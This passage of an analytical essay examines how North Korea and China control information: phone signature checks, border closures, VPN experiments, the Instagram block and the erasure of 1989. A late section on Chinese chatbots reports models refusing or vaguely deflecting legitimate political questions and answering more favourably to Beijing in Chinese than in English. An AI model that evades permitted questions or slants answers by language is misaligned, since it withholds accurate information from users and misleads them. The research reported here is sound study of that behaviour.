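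A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In simplified form, the government computes *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, where *h* is a short numerical fingerprint of a file and *d* is the secret key, and attaches *s* to the file. The phone stores two public numbers, *e* and *n*, and accepts the file only if *s*^*e* mod *n* equals *h*. Changing a single frame of a film changes *h*, so the old signature no longer matches. Nobody knows a practical way to work out *d* from *e* and *n* when *n* is 2,048 binary digits long, as it is on these phones.

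The phone also accepts files that carry its own signature, such as photographs taken with its camera, but not files made on other people's phones. 38 North's *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2017) describes a tablet with the same two signatures on which people could not share files directly. The system therefore blocks anything one citizen might record and pass to another, as well as foreign dramas. A North Korean who filmed a protest could show people the video on her own phone but could not spread it to other phones.

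Phones also record what their users do. An app called Trace Viewer takes screenshots and stores them where the user cannot delete them. On older phones users could view the screenshots, but a model released in 2019 shows only the date and time of each one. Nolan (2025), in *A smuggled North Korean smartphone reveals how the regime censors information*, reports that one phone took a screenshot every five minutes and replaced popular South Korean words with approved ones. According to Mun, in *N. Korean smartphone app evolved from simple ID tool*, an identity app used to run only when another program called it, but it now starts with the phone and runs constantly.

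People have found ways round the controls, and the state has closed most of them. In 2014 some North Koreans were getting online through an open Wi-Fi hotspot, apparently at a foreign embassy. The authorities ordered embassies to shut down their hotspots, and soon afterwards phones could no longer connect to Wi-Fi. Wi-Fi returned in 2018 on a network in Pyongyang that requires an approved device, a SIM card and a password. Two escapees told Williams and Schiess that they had disabled the signature check by connecting a phone to a computer and installing Chinese software. One of them had learned his skills in a state programme for hackers. The 2019 model no longer gives a computer access to its memory.

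The signature check was still in place in March 2026, according to 38 North's *The Big Expansion of North Korea’s Cellular Sector* (2026). Chinese manufacturers make the phones, and North Korean brands install the operating system before selling them. The state can therefore control every legal phone through this one step, whereas the Stasi had to recruit an informant in each workplace. It is less clear how much the police use the data, and Williams and Schiess found no evidence that they were analysing phone records on a large scale.

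### The 2020 law against foreign culture

None of this stops someone from watching a film on a smuggled USB drive, so the state also relies on punishment. In 2020 it adopted the Law on Rejecting Reactionary Thought and Culture. People who possess foreign media can be sentenced to years of forced labour, and those who smuggle or distribute South Korean material, or organise group viewings of it, can be executed. Installing a "phone manipulation program" carries up to three months of labour. An organisation that fails to control its computer network can be fined 1 million to 1.5 million won.

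The death penalty for group viewings makes sense under Kuran's model. Someone who watches alone learns about South Korea, but people who watch together also learn that their neighbours are willing to break the law.

Later laws punish South Korean ways of speaking and tighten control over young people's education. VOA's *UN special rapporteur warns North Korea’s human rights situation has worsened* reports that UN Special Rapporteur Elizabeth Salmón found that the number of capital crimes in the criminal law had risen from 8 to 16, and that seven separate statutes also allow execution. Human Rights Watch's *UN Report Highlights North Korea’s Deepening Repression* (2026) notes reports of more public executions.

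Escapees told OHCHR that before the pandemic, people caught with foreign media could often bribe their way out or were released after a course of "revolutionary" education. A task force called Group 109 now searches homes and devices without warning, and bribes work less often. People reportedly still watch foreign media.

### Dependence on the state for food and work

Until the 1990s, most North Koreans got their food from a state rationing system. It collapsed during a famine that killed at least several hundred thousand people, and survivors came to rely on informal markets instead, which the government tolerated and later helped to expand. In a survey by South Korea's Unification Ministry, about 72% of refugees who had left North Korea between 2016 and 2020 said they had never received state rations.

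North Koreans who lost their state rations built markets to replace them, which is the opposite of dependence as defined here. Since 2020 the government has been dismantling those markets. It has cut their hours and made permits harder to obtain, and state shops have displaced most private grain sellers. The state now sells grain instead of handing it out, and only certain groups, such as soldiers and senior officials, still receive rations.

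The same pattern occurred on a smaller scale with money. Traders had begun using prepaid phone credit as an informal currency. In July 2020 the authorities limited each subscriber to one transfer a day, and that year state companies introduced their own payment systems.

The state controls food, but more than 40% of the population is undernourished, and escapees told OHCHR that people had died of hunger between 2021 and 2023. The UN Secretary-General's 2026 report found that ordinary people still had limited access to food after a good harvest in 2025, partly because of soaring prices and the state's control of distribution (summarised by 김 in *유엔 사무총장 “북한 인권 상황 악화…디지털 감시·통제 강화* for VOA's Korean service).

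All men outside the army and all unmarried women must take jobs in state workplaces, many of which pay little or nothing. Employees commonly pay their employer to let them be absent so they can earn money elsewhere. Married women are exempt, which is why they do much of the trading. North Koreans therefore depend on the state more because of police power than because they have lost the skills to support themselves. Many adults still know how to run a market stall and would probably start again if the state let them, though this will be less true of their children if the restrictions last.

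### The cost of leaving

Leaving North Korea has become far harder. Most refugees used to cross the river border into China and travel through other countries to South Korea. This table combines yearly arrival figures from KEI's *Number of North Korean Defectors Going to South Korea Remains Low* with more recent ones from The Korea Times' *63 N. Korean defectors arrive in S. Korea in 1st half* (2026).

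| Year | Arrivals in South Korea |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,502 |
| 2014 | 1,397 |
| 2016 | 1,418 |
| 2018 | 1,137 |
| 2019 | 1,047 |
| 2020 | 229 |
| 2021 | 63 |
| 2022 | 67 |
| 2023 | 196 |
| 2024 | 236 |
| 2025 | 224 |
| 2026, first half | 63 |

Fewer North Koreans reached South Korea in the six years from 2020 to 2025 than in 2019 alone. Arrivals peaked at more than 2,900 in 2009, so the decline began long before the pandemic. Even in that peak year, only about one North Korean in 9,000 reached the South, and in 2025 about one in 119,000 did. By comparison, one East German in fifty moved west in 1989.

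The number of arrivals also overstates how many people still get out, because many recent arrivals had lived outside North Korea for years. Of the 170 who reached South Korea between July 2025 and March 2026, 151 were victims of trafficking or forced marriage in China, according to UN figures that 김 reports. James Heenan, who heads the UN human rights office in Seoul, says in RTTNews' *North Korea Is Constantly Changing, Like Other Countries, Says Top UN Official* (2026) that even illegal crossings have nearly stopped.

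The Straits Times' *'Currently impossible'* describes a border barrier of fences, cameras and strips of sand that preserve footprints. During the pandemic, guards had orders to shoot on sight. Travelling between provinces requires a permit, so even reaching the border is difficult. Courts sentence people who meant to defect to at least five years in prison.

China also does much to stop North Koreans from escaping. It has reportedly installed hundreds of facial-recognition cameras in the border region, and sent back hundreds of people after North Korea partly reopened the border in 2023. North Korea's barrier therefore depends on a neighbour, as East Germany's did on Hungary. Some of the fall in arrivals may have other causes. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Desperation to Hope* points out that hunger is less severe than in the late 1990s, and some North Korean women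 who have settled in China may no longer want to risk the journey.

People who left North Korea used to send back money and news. OHCHR says that sending either has become extremely difficult, so even North Koreans who would never have dared to leave are worse off.

### What North Koreans know of life elsewhere

The best evidence about foreign media comes from refugees. The Unification Ministry interviewed 6,351 of them between 2013 and 2022 and published the results in 2024. About 83% of those who left between 2016 and 2020 said they had watched foreign videos in North Korea, compared with about 8% of those who left before 2000. Other studies are much smaller. Axios' *The price of a North Korean cell phone* (2017) summarises a 2017 report by the research group InterMedia, which drew on 34 defectors and concluded that the phone network was giving the government more control.

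These samples include only people who left, and viewers of foreign dramas may have been keener to leave. Most refugees are also women from the provinces along the Chinese border, where smuggled goods are easiest to find. The size of the resulting bias is unknown. To illustrate its possible effect, suppose a share *p* of all North Koreans watched foreign videos, and viewers were *k* times as likely as non-viewers to reach South Korea. The share of viewers among refugees would then be *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). If 83% of refugees were viewers, the share of viewers in the whole population would be 83% when *k* is 1, 49% when *k* is 5 and 33% when *k* is 10.

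Bias explains the increase over time less well. If the population's habits had not changed, *k* would have had to grow more than fiftyfold to produce the rise from 8% to 83%. The bias may well have grown somewhat, because hunger drove most refugees out in the 1990s and later refugees often had other reasons for leaving. But cheap disc players and USB drives spread in the same period, so a real increase in viewing is much more likely.

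By 2020 a large minority of North Koreans, and possibly a majority, had seen pictures of a richer country. Nobody has comparable evidence for the years since. The head of a Seoul centre that documents abuses says in Asia Today's *올해 상반기 韓입국 탈북민 63명...코로나 이후 최저치* that recent conditions are hard to establish because fewer refugees arrive and more of them have lived abroad for a long time. The closure therefore removes much of the evidence needed to tell whether it is working.

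It is also unclear how the dramas affected people's loyalty. Gyuri Kang, who escaped by boat in 2023, told a UN hearing that the dramas were more believable than state propaganda. Heenan says that some people learned how different life was only when they reached China and saw everyone eating white rice, a luxury at home. Both accounts come from people who left, and nobody can survey those who watched and stayed. In East Germany, Western television seems to have made viewers slightly more content. North Koreans might react differently, since the gap in living standards is far wider and they risk prison by watching.

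The government's fear of foreign media is weak evidence that foreign media threaten it, since East German officials also feared Western television. But Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea at Kookmin University in Seoul, told AFP that outside information was the greatest threat to the leadership's long-term survival, and that rulers who allowed outside contact would probably be overthrown and perhaps killed.

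Loss of alternatives is the least complete of the three mechanisms, because most adults grew up with smuggled films, markets or relatives in China and cannot simply forget them. A child born in 2015, however, may never encounter any of these.

### Two hereditary successions

Caplan argued that totalitarian states usually loosen their control when a founder dies and a less committed successor takes over. Power in North Korea has passed to a new leader twice, each time after the previous one died.

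Kim Il Sung died in July 1994, as the famine was beginning. His son Kim Jong Il had been the acknowledged heir since 1980 and already controlled much of the party and army. Kim Jong Un had far less time to prepare. He was in his late twenties when his father died in December 2011, and state media had first presented him to the public about fifteen months earlier. Escapees told OHCHR that they had felt hopeful at first, and in 2012 Kim Jong Un promised that people would not have to tighten their belts again. Purges began in mid-2013. That December he had his uncle, Jang Song Thaek, executed, and he reportedly had several other senior officials executed over the next two years.

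Hereditary rule may explain part of the difference from Moscow. Khrushchev could condemn Stalin and remain a legitimate communist leader, but a Kim who condemned his father would be attacking his own claim to rule. An heir also has more to lose than a party official who might find another career under a new system. South Korea would probably absorb a defeated North, much as West Germany absorbed the East, and South Korean courts might try the former rulers.

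Kim Jong Un's life casts doubt on the idea that leaders lose faith in their system when they see freer countries. He reportedly spent several years at school in Switzerland. Whatever he concluded about living standards there, he did not become a reformer like Gorbachev. A ruler who no longer believes the propaganda can still keep the border closed because he fears what would happen if he opened it.

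Economic controls did loosen after the first succession, though. Markets spread under Kim Jong Il because the state could no longer feed people, but there was no political reform, and his son later reversed much of the loosening. Two successions are also too few to prove much. If each had an even chance of bringing serious reform, there would still be a one-in-four chance that neither did.

### Other reasons why the regime has survived

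North Korea's survival may not need a special explanation. A regime with the same 2% chance of collapsing each year has about a 21% chance of lasting 78 years. Of five such regimes founded in the same year, one would typically survive that long, and writers looking for an example of permanence would choose that one.

Several factors may have lowered the hazard, and more than one could have contributed, since each affects a different way a regime can end. Nuclear weapons discourage invasion, but North Korea did not test one until 2006, when the state was 58 years old. Before then, artillery within range of Seoul and a 1961 defence treaty with China already made invasion very dangerous. Nuclear weapons are also of little use against a coup or a crowd in Pyongyang.

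Chinese support also reduces the risk that the regime will fall. China accounts for most of North Korea's trade and sends back its refugees, and Lankov says that Beijing prefers the Kim dynasty to instability. When Soviet aid ended around 1991, the economy collapsed but the regime survived. North Korea had a large army of its own and, unlike East Germany, a second protector in neighboring China.

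Payments to the elite make a palace coup less attractive. Only favoured people may live in Pyongyang, and senior officials still receive rations. Much of the payment comes from the public through bribes. Almost all the former senior officials whom OHCHR interviewed said they could not avoid taking bribes, because their salaries were low and their offices had to raise money. Ordinary trade and travel are often illegal, so officials can demand money to overlook them. These bribes cover part of the cost of repression, although corruption also lets some forbidden films and phones through.

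Violence is the simplest explanation for the regime's survival. The state operates at least four political prison camps, and it sometimes imprisons the families of those it accuses. This would deter many people from dissent even if they were well informed about South Korea. An official who sees a colleague executed for disloyalty has a strong reason to stay loyal, whatever he believes.

The timing helps somewhat in weighing these explanations against information control. Both successions came before the closure reached its present form. The signature system dates from about 2012, the tighter Chinese border from the years that followed, and the law on foreign culture from 2020. In 2011 more than 2,700 North Koreans reached the South, markets were growing, and smuggled films were common. The regime survived anyway, so it cannot have needed near-total control of information at the time. The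 older controls, such as altered radios and the ban on travel, may still have mattered.

A comparison with East Germany also cannot isolate the effect of information. Both states ruled the poorer half of a divided nation, but they differed in at least two other ways. East Germany let its people watch West German television, and it lost its protector before it fell. With only two cases, either difference could explain why East Germany fell and North Korea did not. The Communist parties of China, Vietnam and Laos have stayed in power while allowing much more foreign travel and trade than North Korea does.

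A third succession would be a better test, because it would be the first under the present controls. Kim Jong Un is in his early forties, so the succession could be decades away. By then most North Koreans may not remember the markets and smuggled films of his father's time.

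## China: internet filtering and the memory of 1989

China's Communist Party keeps its country far more open than the Kim family keeps North Korea. In a typical year before the pandemic, Chinese citizens made well over a hundred million trips across the border. Hundreds of thousands study at foreign universities, where libraries hold books on the party's worst acts. Yet many young Chinese appear to know little about the protests of 1989, the largest the party has faced, which ended when the army shot civilians in Beijing. If people can remain unaware of such an event when they could learn about it abroad, loss of alternatives does not require a closed border.

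### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding. A government uses fear when it threatens to punish people for reading or spreading something, friction when it makes information slow or difficult to reach, and flooding when it buries information under other material. Her book *Censored* compares China's internet controls to a tax on information rather than a ban. Determined people can usually get around the controls, and Roberts argues that this suits the government better than a perfect barrier would.

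Censoring a whole population through fear is difficult. Police have to find the offenders, and people learn from every publicised case which subjects worry the government. Roberts says in Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020) that the Chinese government directs fear particularly at journalists and prominent social media users, so that they censor themselves.

The Chinese government can make information hard to reach with few arrests because companies do most of the censoring. Domestic platforms can lose their business if they carry forbidden material, so they screen keywords and delete posts. The state runs the Great Firewall, which has filtered traffic from abroad since 2003. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports that it blocked 9 of the world's 20 leading news sites at the time of the research. Anyone could get round it with a virtual private network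 (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer in another country. The best VPNs cost about $25 a month and some were free, but only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one.

A small delay can stop most people from reading something. Suppose a hundred people would like to read a certain report, but ninety of them would spend no more than a minute finding it and the other ten would spend up to an hour. A filter that adds five minutes to the search would stop the ninety but not the ten. Those ten probably include the exporters and scientists who need foreign websites for their work and would complain most about a complete ban.

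Most people do not notice friction when it happens to them. A blocked page looks much like a bad connection, and search results don't show what has been removed. Roberts explains to Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that friction and flooding reroute users without making the censorship obvious. Domestic substitutes make this easier, since someone who cannot open Twitter can open Weibo. In 2017 all ten of the most visited websites in China were domestic, compared with four of the top ten in Hong Kong. More than 99% of the students in Chen and Yang's research knew that censorship existed, but they disagreed widely about how much it hid from them.

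Flooding is even harder to recognise, because nothing is missing. Roberts, Gary King and Jennifer Pan estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. Most praised the country or changed the subject, and few argued with critics.

### What Beijing students did with free access

If friction alone kept people uninformed, removing it would lead them to read foreign news. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this with 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, one of them among China's most prestigious and liberal. They set aside 331 students who already used tools to bypass the filter and randomly divided the other 1,476 into groups.

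| Group | Students | Free uncensored internet | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |
| Existing users | 331 | Already had it | No |

Free access meant an 18-month subscription to one of the best VPNs on the market, which took less than a minute to install. The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and explained how their coverage differed from that of domestic media. For the next two, they could take four short quizzes and earn $2.50 on each for a correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the New York Times. Students who received encouragement without access could not open these sites. Their views on the media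 stayed the same as the control group's, so the newsletters and payments did not change opinions by themselves.

Access alone led few students to read foreign news regularly. Only 55% of those who received a VPN subscription without encouragement activated it, while 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account in the same way activated that within a week. Students who actively used their VPN spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but mostly not on news. Fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites, and the number did not grow over the following months.

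The newsletters also had little effect, but the quizzes increased reading. While the quizzes lasted, students who had activated the VPN read the New York Times for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. Over the next year, students with access and encouragement averaged 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than those with access alone. This is not much reading, although paid subscribers in the United States averaged only about 13 minutes a week. The students read more when there was more censored news, and their reading rose by 157% in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth that implicated relatives of Chinese leaders. When the free subscription ran out, 23% paid to renew it, while fewer than 1% of the control group bought one at the same price.

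Even this modest reading changed what the students knew and thought. They correctly answered about 0.9 more of seven questions on recent censored events, and they were 42% more likely to have heard of protests in Hong Kong and elsewhere in Greater China over the previous decade. Their trust in the central government fell by 1.58 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They expected the economy to grow by 5.9%, nearly a percentage point less than other students expected. Students who had known least or had viewed the government most favourably changed the most.

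They did not become more likely to protest or to vote in local elections, but SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that the share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad rose by 13.5 percentage points from 21.1%. A government can tolerate plans to study abroad more easily than protest.

### Why the students had not looked before

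Fear seems a poor explanation for the students' lack of interest. To check for it, Chen and Yang gave half of them a list of five statements, including "I completely trust the central government of China", and asked how many they agreed with. The other half got a list of the other four statements and answered the one about trust directly. Comparing the average counts shows what share of the first half rejected the statement about trust, without revealing who did. That share was 69.7%, compared with 68.9% of those who answered directly. These students were therefore not falsifying their preferences, at least on this question, though admitting to less than complete trust is not very dangerous. Any fear of punishment would also have to be weak if $2.50 could overcome it.

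Chen and Yang think that students mainly underestimated what foreign news would add to what they already read. They describe the choice as a gamble on an unfamiliar source. Suppose that trying a foreign newspaper takes an hour of effort, and that the benefit of a good one over the year would be worth ten hours of effort. A student who thinks there is a 5% chance that it is good expects a benefit worth only half an hour, so she never tries it and never discovers that she was wrong. A small payment can make the first trial worthwhile, and if she likes what she reads, she continues without being paid.

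The low demand in this account is a kind of hysteresis. Years of blocking leave people with no reason to value foreign news, so they may keep ignoring it for some time after the blocking ends. The same reasoning implies that brief encouragement to read foreign news can also have a lasting effect. The experiment cannot rule out simpler explanations, such as habit. Its participants were unusually privileged, and 24% dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates across groups. Police have since fined some people for using VPNs, so fear may now be a bigger reason people avoid foreign news.

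### Why the news did not spread

A few well-informed students could inform everyone else. Students at these universities live four to a room, so Chen and Yang could measure whether those who read foreign news told their roommates about it. Among untreated students, 56% of those with no treated roommate could answer a question about the Panama Papers, compared with 78% of those with one treated roommate. Other stories spread much less. Across eleven questions, a student who knew of an event told a given roommate without access about it roughly 12% of the time.

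At that rate, news does not spread far unaided. If each person who hears a story has three roommates who have not heard it, that person informs 0.12 × 3 = 0.36 of them on average. Each of those roommates informs another 0.36 people on average, and so on, so the whole chain adds 0.36 + 0.36² + 0.36³ + …, or about 0.56 people for each original reader. The story would keep spreading only if each person had more than eight such contacts. But Chen and Yang could observe only what passed between roommates, and the students also had friends and classmates elsewhere.

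Political danger may have little to do with this low rate. Chen and Yang cite a study in which neutral information passed between Harvard undergraduates at a rate of 10.3%. Censorship also makes it harder for information to spread, because someone who has never heard of an event cannot ask about it, and students who had read about one tended to assume that their friends already knew. VPN users also tended to room together. About 75% of existing users had a roommate who used one, compared with 27% of other students.

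Chen and Yang then simulated giving the treatment to every student in the population. Free access alone would raise the share who knew about the Panama Papers by three percentage points. Adding encouragement would raise it by another 30 points, to 98%, and it would stay above 90% after the subsidy ended. The 90% figure assumes that 72% of the newly exposed students would pay for access. In the experiment, 52% renewed their subscription or said they would buy another tool, so the estimate may be optimistic. The simulation also assumes that the government would not respond, which seems unlikely because it had already blocked the New York Times.

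### The Instagram block of 2014

Blocking a popular service can give people a reason to cross the filter. On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts tracked the effect through posts tagged with a location in mainland China. The number of people posting each day fell by almost half, and the 53% who continued could do so only with a VPN. VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people crossed the firewall to keep using Instagram.

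Once past the filter, they could reach everything else the government had blocked. New Twitter accounts from China increased by more than 600% that day. Almost 80% of the accounts the newcomers first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, but within a day or so the newcomers were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of blocked political pages on the Chinese-language Wikipedia rose by about 160,000. Readers looked up the Hong Kong protests and older subjects that long-standing VPN users would have found years before, including the killings of 1989.

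This appears to conflict with the experiment in Beijing, where free access hardly led anyone to political material. The number of people involved helps to reconcile the two findings. Even if all the extra Wikipedia views had come from mainland China, they would amount to only one or two for every hundred people who crossed the firewall. A very large group with little interest in politics can still produce a noticeable number of curious readers. Three years later, Hobbs and Roberts looked at Twitter users discussing the death of Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner. People who had joined in the week of the block were about half as likely as ordinary newcomers to discuss it, but so many had joined that they still raised the total number of users who did.

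The Open Technology Fund points out that Instagram users could have downloaded a VPN earlier but did so only when they lost something they used every day. Hobbs and Roberts expect a block to backfire when it is sudden, when no domestic service can replace what people lose and when the government rarely punishes evasion. Blocking Google went better for the censors. The government slowed the service for about four years before blocking it completely, which gave users time to gradually stop using it. VPNs became less reliable in the months after the Instagram block. Hobbs and Roberts think the government may have been reacting to the rise in evasion, but they could not be certain.

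Crises can have the same effect without a new block. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and Roberts, 2022) found that more people crossed the firewall when the pandemic began, and that they reached politically sensitive material there. Roberts calls this an "Achilles heel of friction" in APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. Friction works well in quiet years but deters people least during crises, when a government most needs them not to look.

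### How 1989 disappeared from public life

In April 1989, students gathered in Tiananmen Square to mourn Hu Yaobang, a reformist party leader. They stayed to demand a free press and talks with the government, and protests spread to hundreds of cities. On the night of 3 June and the following morning, soldiers shot their way into central Beijing, killing people mainly on the roads leading to the square. The government acknowledged about 300 deaths, including soldiers. Other estimates range from several hundred to a few thousand.

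At first the party widely publicised its own account of 1989, in which the army had put down a "counter-revolutionary riot", and state television repeatedly showed burnt vehicles and dead soldiers. Once the protest leaders were in prison or abroad, officials began to use the milder phrase "political disturbance", and then mostly stopped mentioning the protests. School history books published soon after 1989 gave a short official version, which later books shortened or left out. In the 1990s, a patriotic education campaign encouraged pupils to be angry about a different part of history, China's humiliation by foreign powers.

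Search engines and social media have to remove references to the killings of 4 June 1989 as fast as people invent them. Users wrote "35 May" instead of 4 June until the platforms blocked that too. On 4 June 2012 the Shanghai stock index fell by 64.89 points, which matched the date (6/4/89), and Weibo blocked searches for the index. Censorship can also draw attention to the killings. In June 2022 the popular online salesman Li Jiaqi showed viewers an ice-cream cake shaped like a tank, and his broadcast abruptly went off the air. Many of his young fans asked why, and some learned about the killings from the answers.

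Censors have to know what to delete, so they preserve a record of what they remove. In 2019 the journalist Li Yuan reported in The New York Times that Beyondsoft, a company that screens content for Chinese websites, had to teach its young recruits about the events of 1989 because many had never heard of them.

Police prevent public mourning on the mainland and watch the relatives of the dead each June. Hong Kong was the only Chinese city where large crowds could mourn openly. Every year from 1990 to 2019, people held a candlelight vigil in Victoria Park on 4 June. In 2019 the organisers put the crowd at more than 180,000 and the police put it at 37,000. Police banned the vigil in 2020, citing the pandemic, and thousands came anyway. Weeks later Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. Police banned the vigil again in 2021, and that September prosecutors charged the organising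 group and its leaders with inciting subversion. The group disbanded, its museum closed, and the University of Hong Kong removed a statue commemorating the dead. Since 2023, groups loyal to Beijing have held a food fair in the park around the anniversary.

Anyone in Hong Kong could have read about 1989 at home, but at the vigil in the park each person could also see tens of thousands of others who remembered it. Kuran's model requires this kind of knowledge before hidden opposition can become a revolt.

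### What the "Tank Man" test can show

The best-known evidence that young Chinese have forgotten 1989 comes from the journalist Louisa Lim. For her book *The People's Republic of Amnesia* (2014), she showed 100 students at four Beijing universities the "Tank Man" photograph, in which a man with shopping bags stands in front of a column of tanks. Only 15 identified it. Others guessed that it came from another country, such as South Korea, or showed a military parade.

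Lim approached whoever she happened to meet, so her result does not show what share of all students would have recognised the photograph. Even with a random sample of a hundred, the true figure could have been anywhere between about 9% and 23%. Some students may also have pretended not to know, since a stranger was asking them about a forbidden subject. Others could have heard about the shootings from their parents without ever seeing the photograph, which is famous mainly outside China.

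Those problems mostly suggest that Lim's figure understates what students knew. But she asked students at some of the best universities in Beijing, close to where the killings happened, and students elsewhere would probably have known less. The test is good evidence that many educated Chinese don't recognize an image familiar to much of the world, though it doesn't show how many have never heard of the killings.

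### What a new textbook changed

Schools can promote political views as well as leave things out. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school politics textbooks, which the government openly intended to shape pupils' beliefs. VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology* quotes one of the textbook writers, who described the work as "an act at the state level". The new books gave more coverage to the rule of law in China and the faults of unrestrained markets. They praised orderly political participation and warned that participation without the party's leadership would be disorderly.

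Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used the timing of the change to measure its effect. Provinces adopted the books in different years, and pupils who started high school a year too early used the old ones throughout. Suppose one province switched in 2008 and another in 2010. We can then compare pupils who started in 2007 with those who started in 2008:

effect of the new books = (change in average opinion in the province that switched) − (change in the province that did not)

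If average trust in officials rose from 3.2 to 3.5 in the first province and from 3.2 to 3.3 in the second, the estimated effect would be 0.2. Subtracting the second change removes the influence of anything that affected both provinces equally, such as a national scandal. The study applied this method to nearly 2,000 Peking University students from 29 provinces.

The books changed several of the students' opinions in the direction the government wanted. Students who had used them trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and saw China as more democratic. They were also more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets. These differences persisted in 2013, up to four years after the students had left school. The books had no clear effect on national identity or political activity, and they made students less willing to protect the environment, contrary to the government's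 aims.

Fewer than one in five Peking University students answered the survey, and all had done extremely well in an entrance exam based on their own textbooks, old or new. They may have learned the official view better than most pupils, or become better at repeating it. Cantoni and colleagues wrote their questions to avoid resembling an exam, and found that the answers did not look like a list of officially correct ones. The results show that students can absorb the government's view even when they know that the government chose it and they could look up other views online. The results concern what the books added, so they are not evidence about the effect of omitting 1989.

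### How Chinese chatbots answer

A chatbot gives one answer, while a search engine gives a list of results, so a chatbot user has fewer chances to notice that something is missing. Companies in China must register a generative AI service with the national internet regulator before offering it to the public. By November 2025, companies had registered 611 services, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

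In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. CEIAS reports refusal rates of 30% to 60% for the Chinese models and 0% to 3% for the Western ones. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies were shorter and less accurate. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that it came more from censorship than from technical weakness. But Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, and models have changed greatly since.

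A newer test, *InfoOps Bench* (2026), gave nineteen models requests based on fifty well-founded claims critical of China, including that the military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. Ten of the models complied with these requests less often than with other political ones, but the gap was under ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5, an American model, complied with 83% of them, compared with 70% of harmless political requests. Censorship explained part of the reluctance to handle political material among models from the two Chinese laboratories in the test.

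*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four Chinese models and found that they avoided political requests without refusing them in 23% of their answers in Chinese but only 2% in English. For instance, they sent the user to official channels or buried the answer in qualifications. This is closer to what Roberts calls friction than to fear, because a user who is refused at least learns that the subject is forbidden, whereas one who gets a vague answer may think there is little to know.

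If a company filters a model's replies, someone who runs the model on her own computer can avoid the filter, but training can also put the restriction into the model itself. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evasions by DeepSeek's R1 model that occur in several languages and carry over to smaller models trained on its output. Developers abroad who build on such a model could therefore pass Chinese restrictions to people who have never used a Chinese service.

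Foreign models are not a perfectly neutral standard. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese politicians than about others. It also found that Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Some of the refusals it counted occurred only because the model did not know the person. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

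None of this research measured what users believed or remembered afterwards. The Beijing experiment suggests that many would never ask a chatbot about 1989, so its answer would have little effect on them. The effect could be larger on someone who has heard a rumour and asks whether it is true.

### Whether a forgotten alternative can return

China's government has not destroyed the record of 1989. The Tiananmen Mothers, a group of bereaved relatives, have named more than 200 of the dead. Zhao Ziyang, the party leader who lost his post for opposing martial law, secretly recorded his memoirs under house arrest, and friends smuggled the tapes out for publication in 2009. People still hold vigils in Taipei, London and New York. People who were 20 in 1989 are now 57 and can tell their children what they saw, although some keep quiet for fear that a child will repeat it at school.

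People can also think of alternatives that nobody has told them about. The students of 1989 had never lived in a democracy, and many had only a vague idea of how one worked. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against pandemic controls by holding up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called on Xi Jinping to resign. Many of the protesters had not yet been born in 1989. The party itself also promotes some ideas that could threaten its rule. It celebrates the student protests of 4 May 1919 as part of its own history, and it uses its new politics textbook to teach pupils to cherish their voting rights.

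Surviving records do little, however, if nobody looks for them. A student who has never heard of the killings has no reason to search for them, and the experiment in Beijing suggests that she probably wouldn't even with free access. If she did find out, there would be only about a 12% chance that any one roommate learned of it from her. People who know about 1989 but think that hardly anyone else does are not much closer to acting together than people who know nothing. Likewise, an idea for a different government becomes a political force only when people can discuss it and see that others want it too.

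Forgetting could also work against the party. People who remember 1989 know that a million citizens once marched through Beijing, but they also know that the army was willing to kill them. Parents who lived through it have warned their children to stay out of politics. A generation that knows about neither the marches nor the shooting lacks both an example to follow and a reason to be afraid, and nobody has measured which matters more.

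Soviet history includes a recovery after a much longer silence. In 1940 the Soviet secret police murdered nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners, many in the forest of Katyn, and for almost half a century Moscow blamed the Germans. Polish families and exiles preserved the true account. Gorbachev's government admitted responsibility in 1990, and in 1992 Russia released the order for the killings, which the party had kept in its archive. The truth returned to public life quickly once the government stopped suppressing it. Katyn shows that a memory can outlast censorship, but it doesn't show that memory can end censorship, because the controls loosened first.

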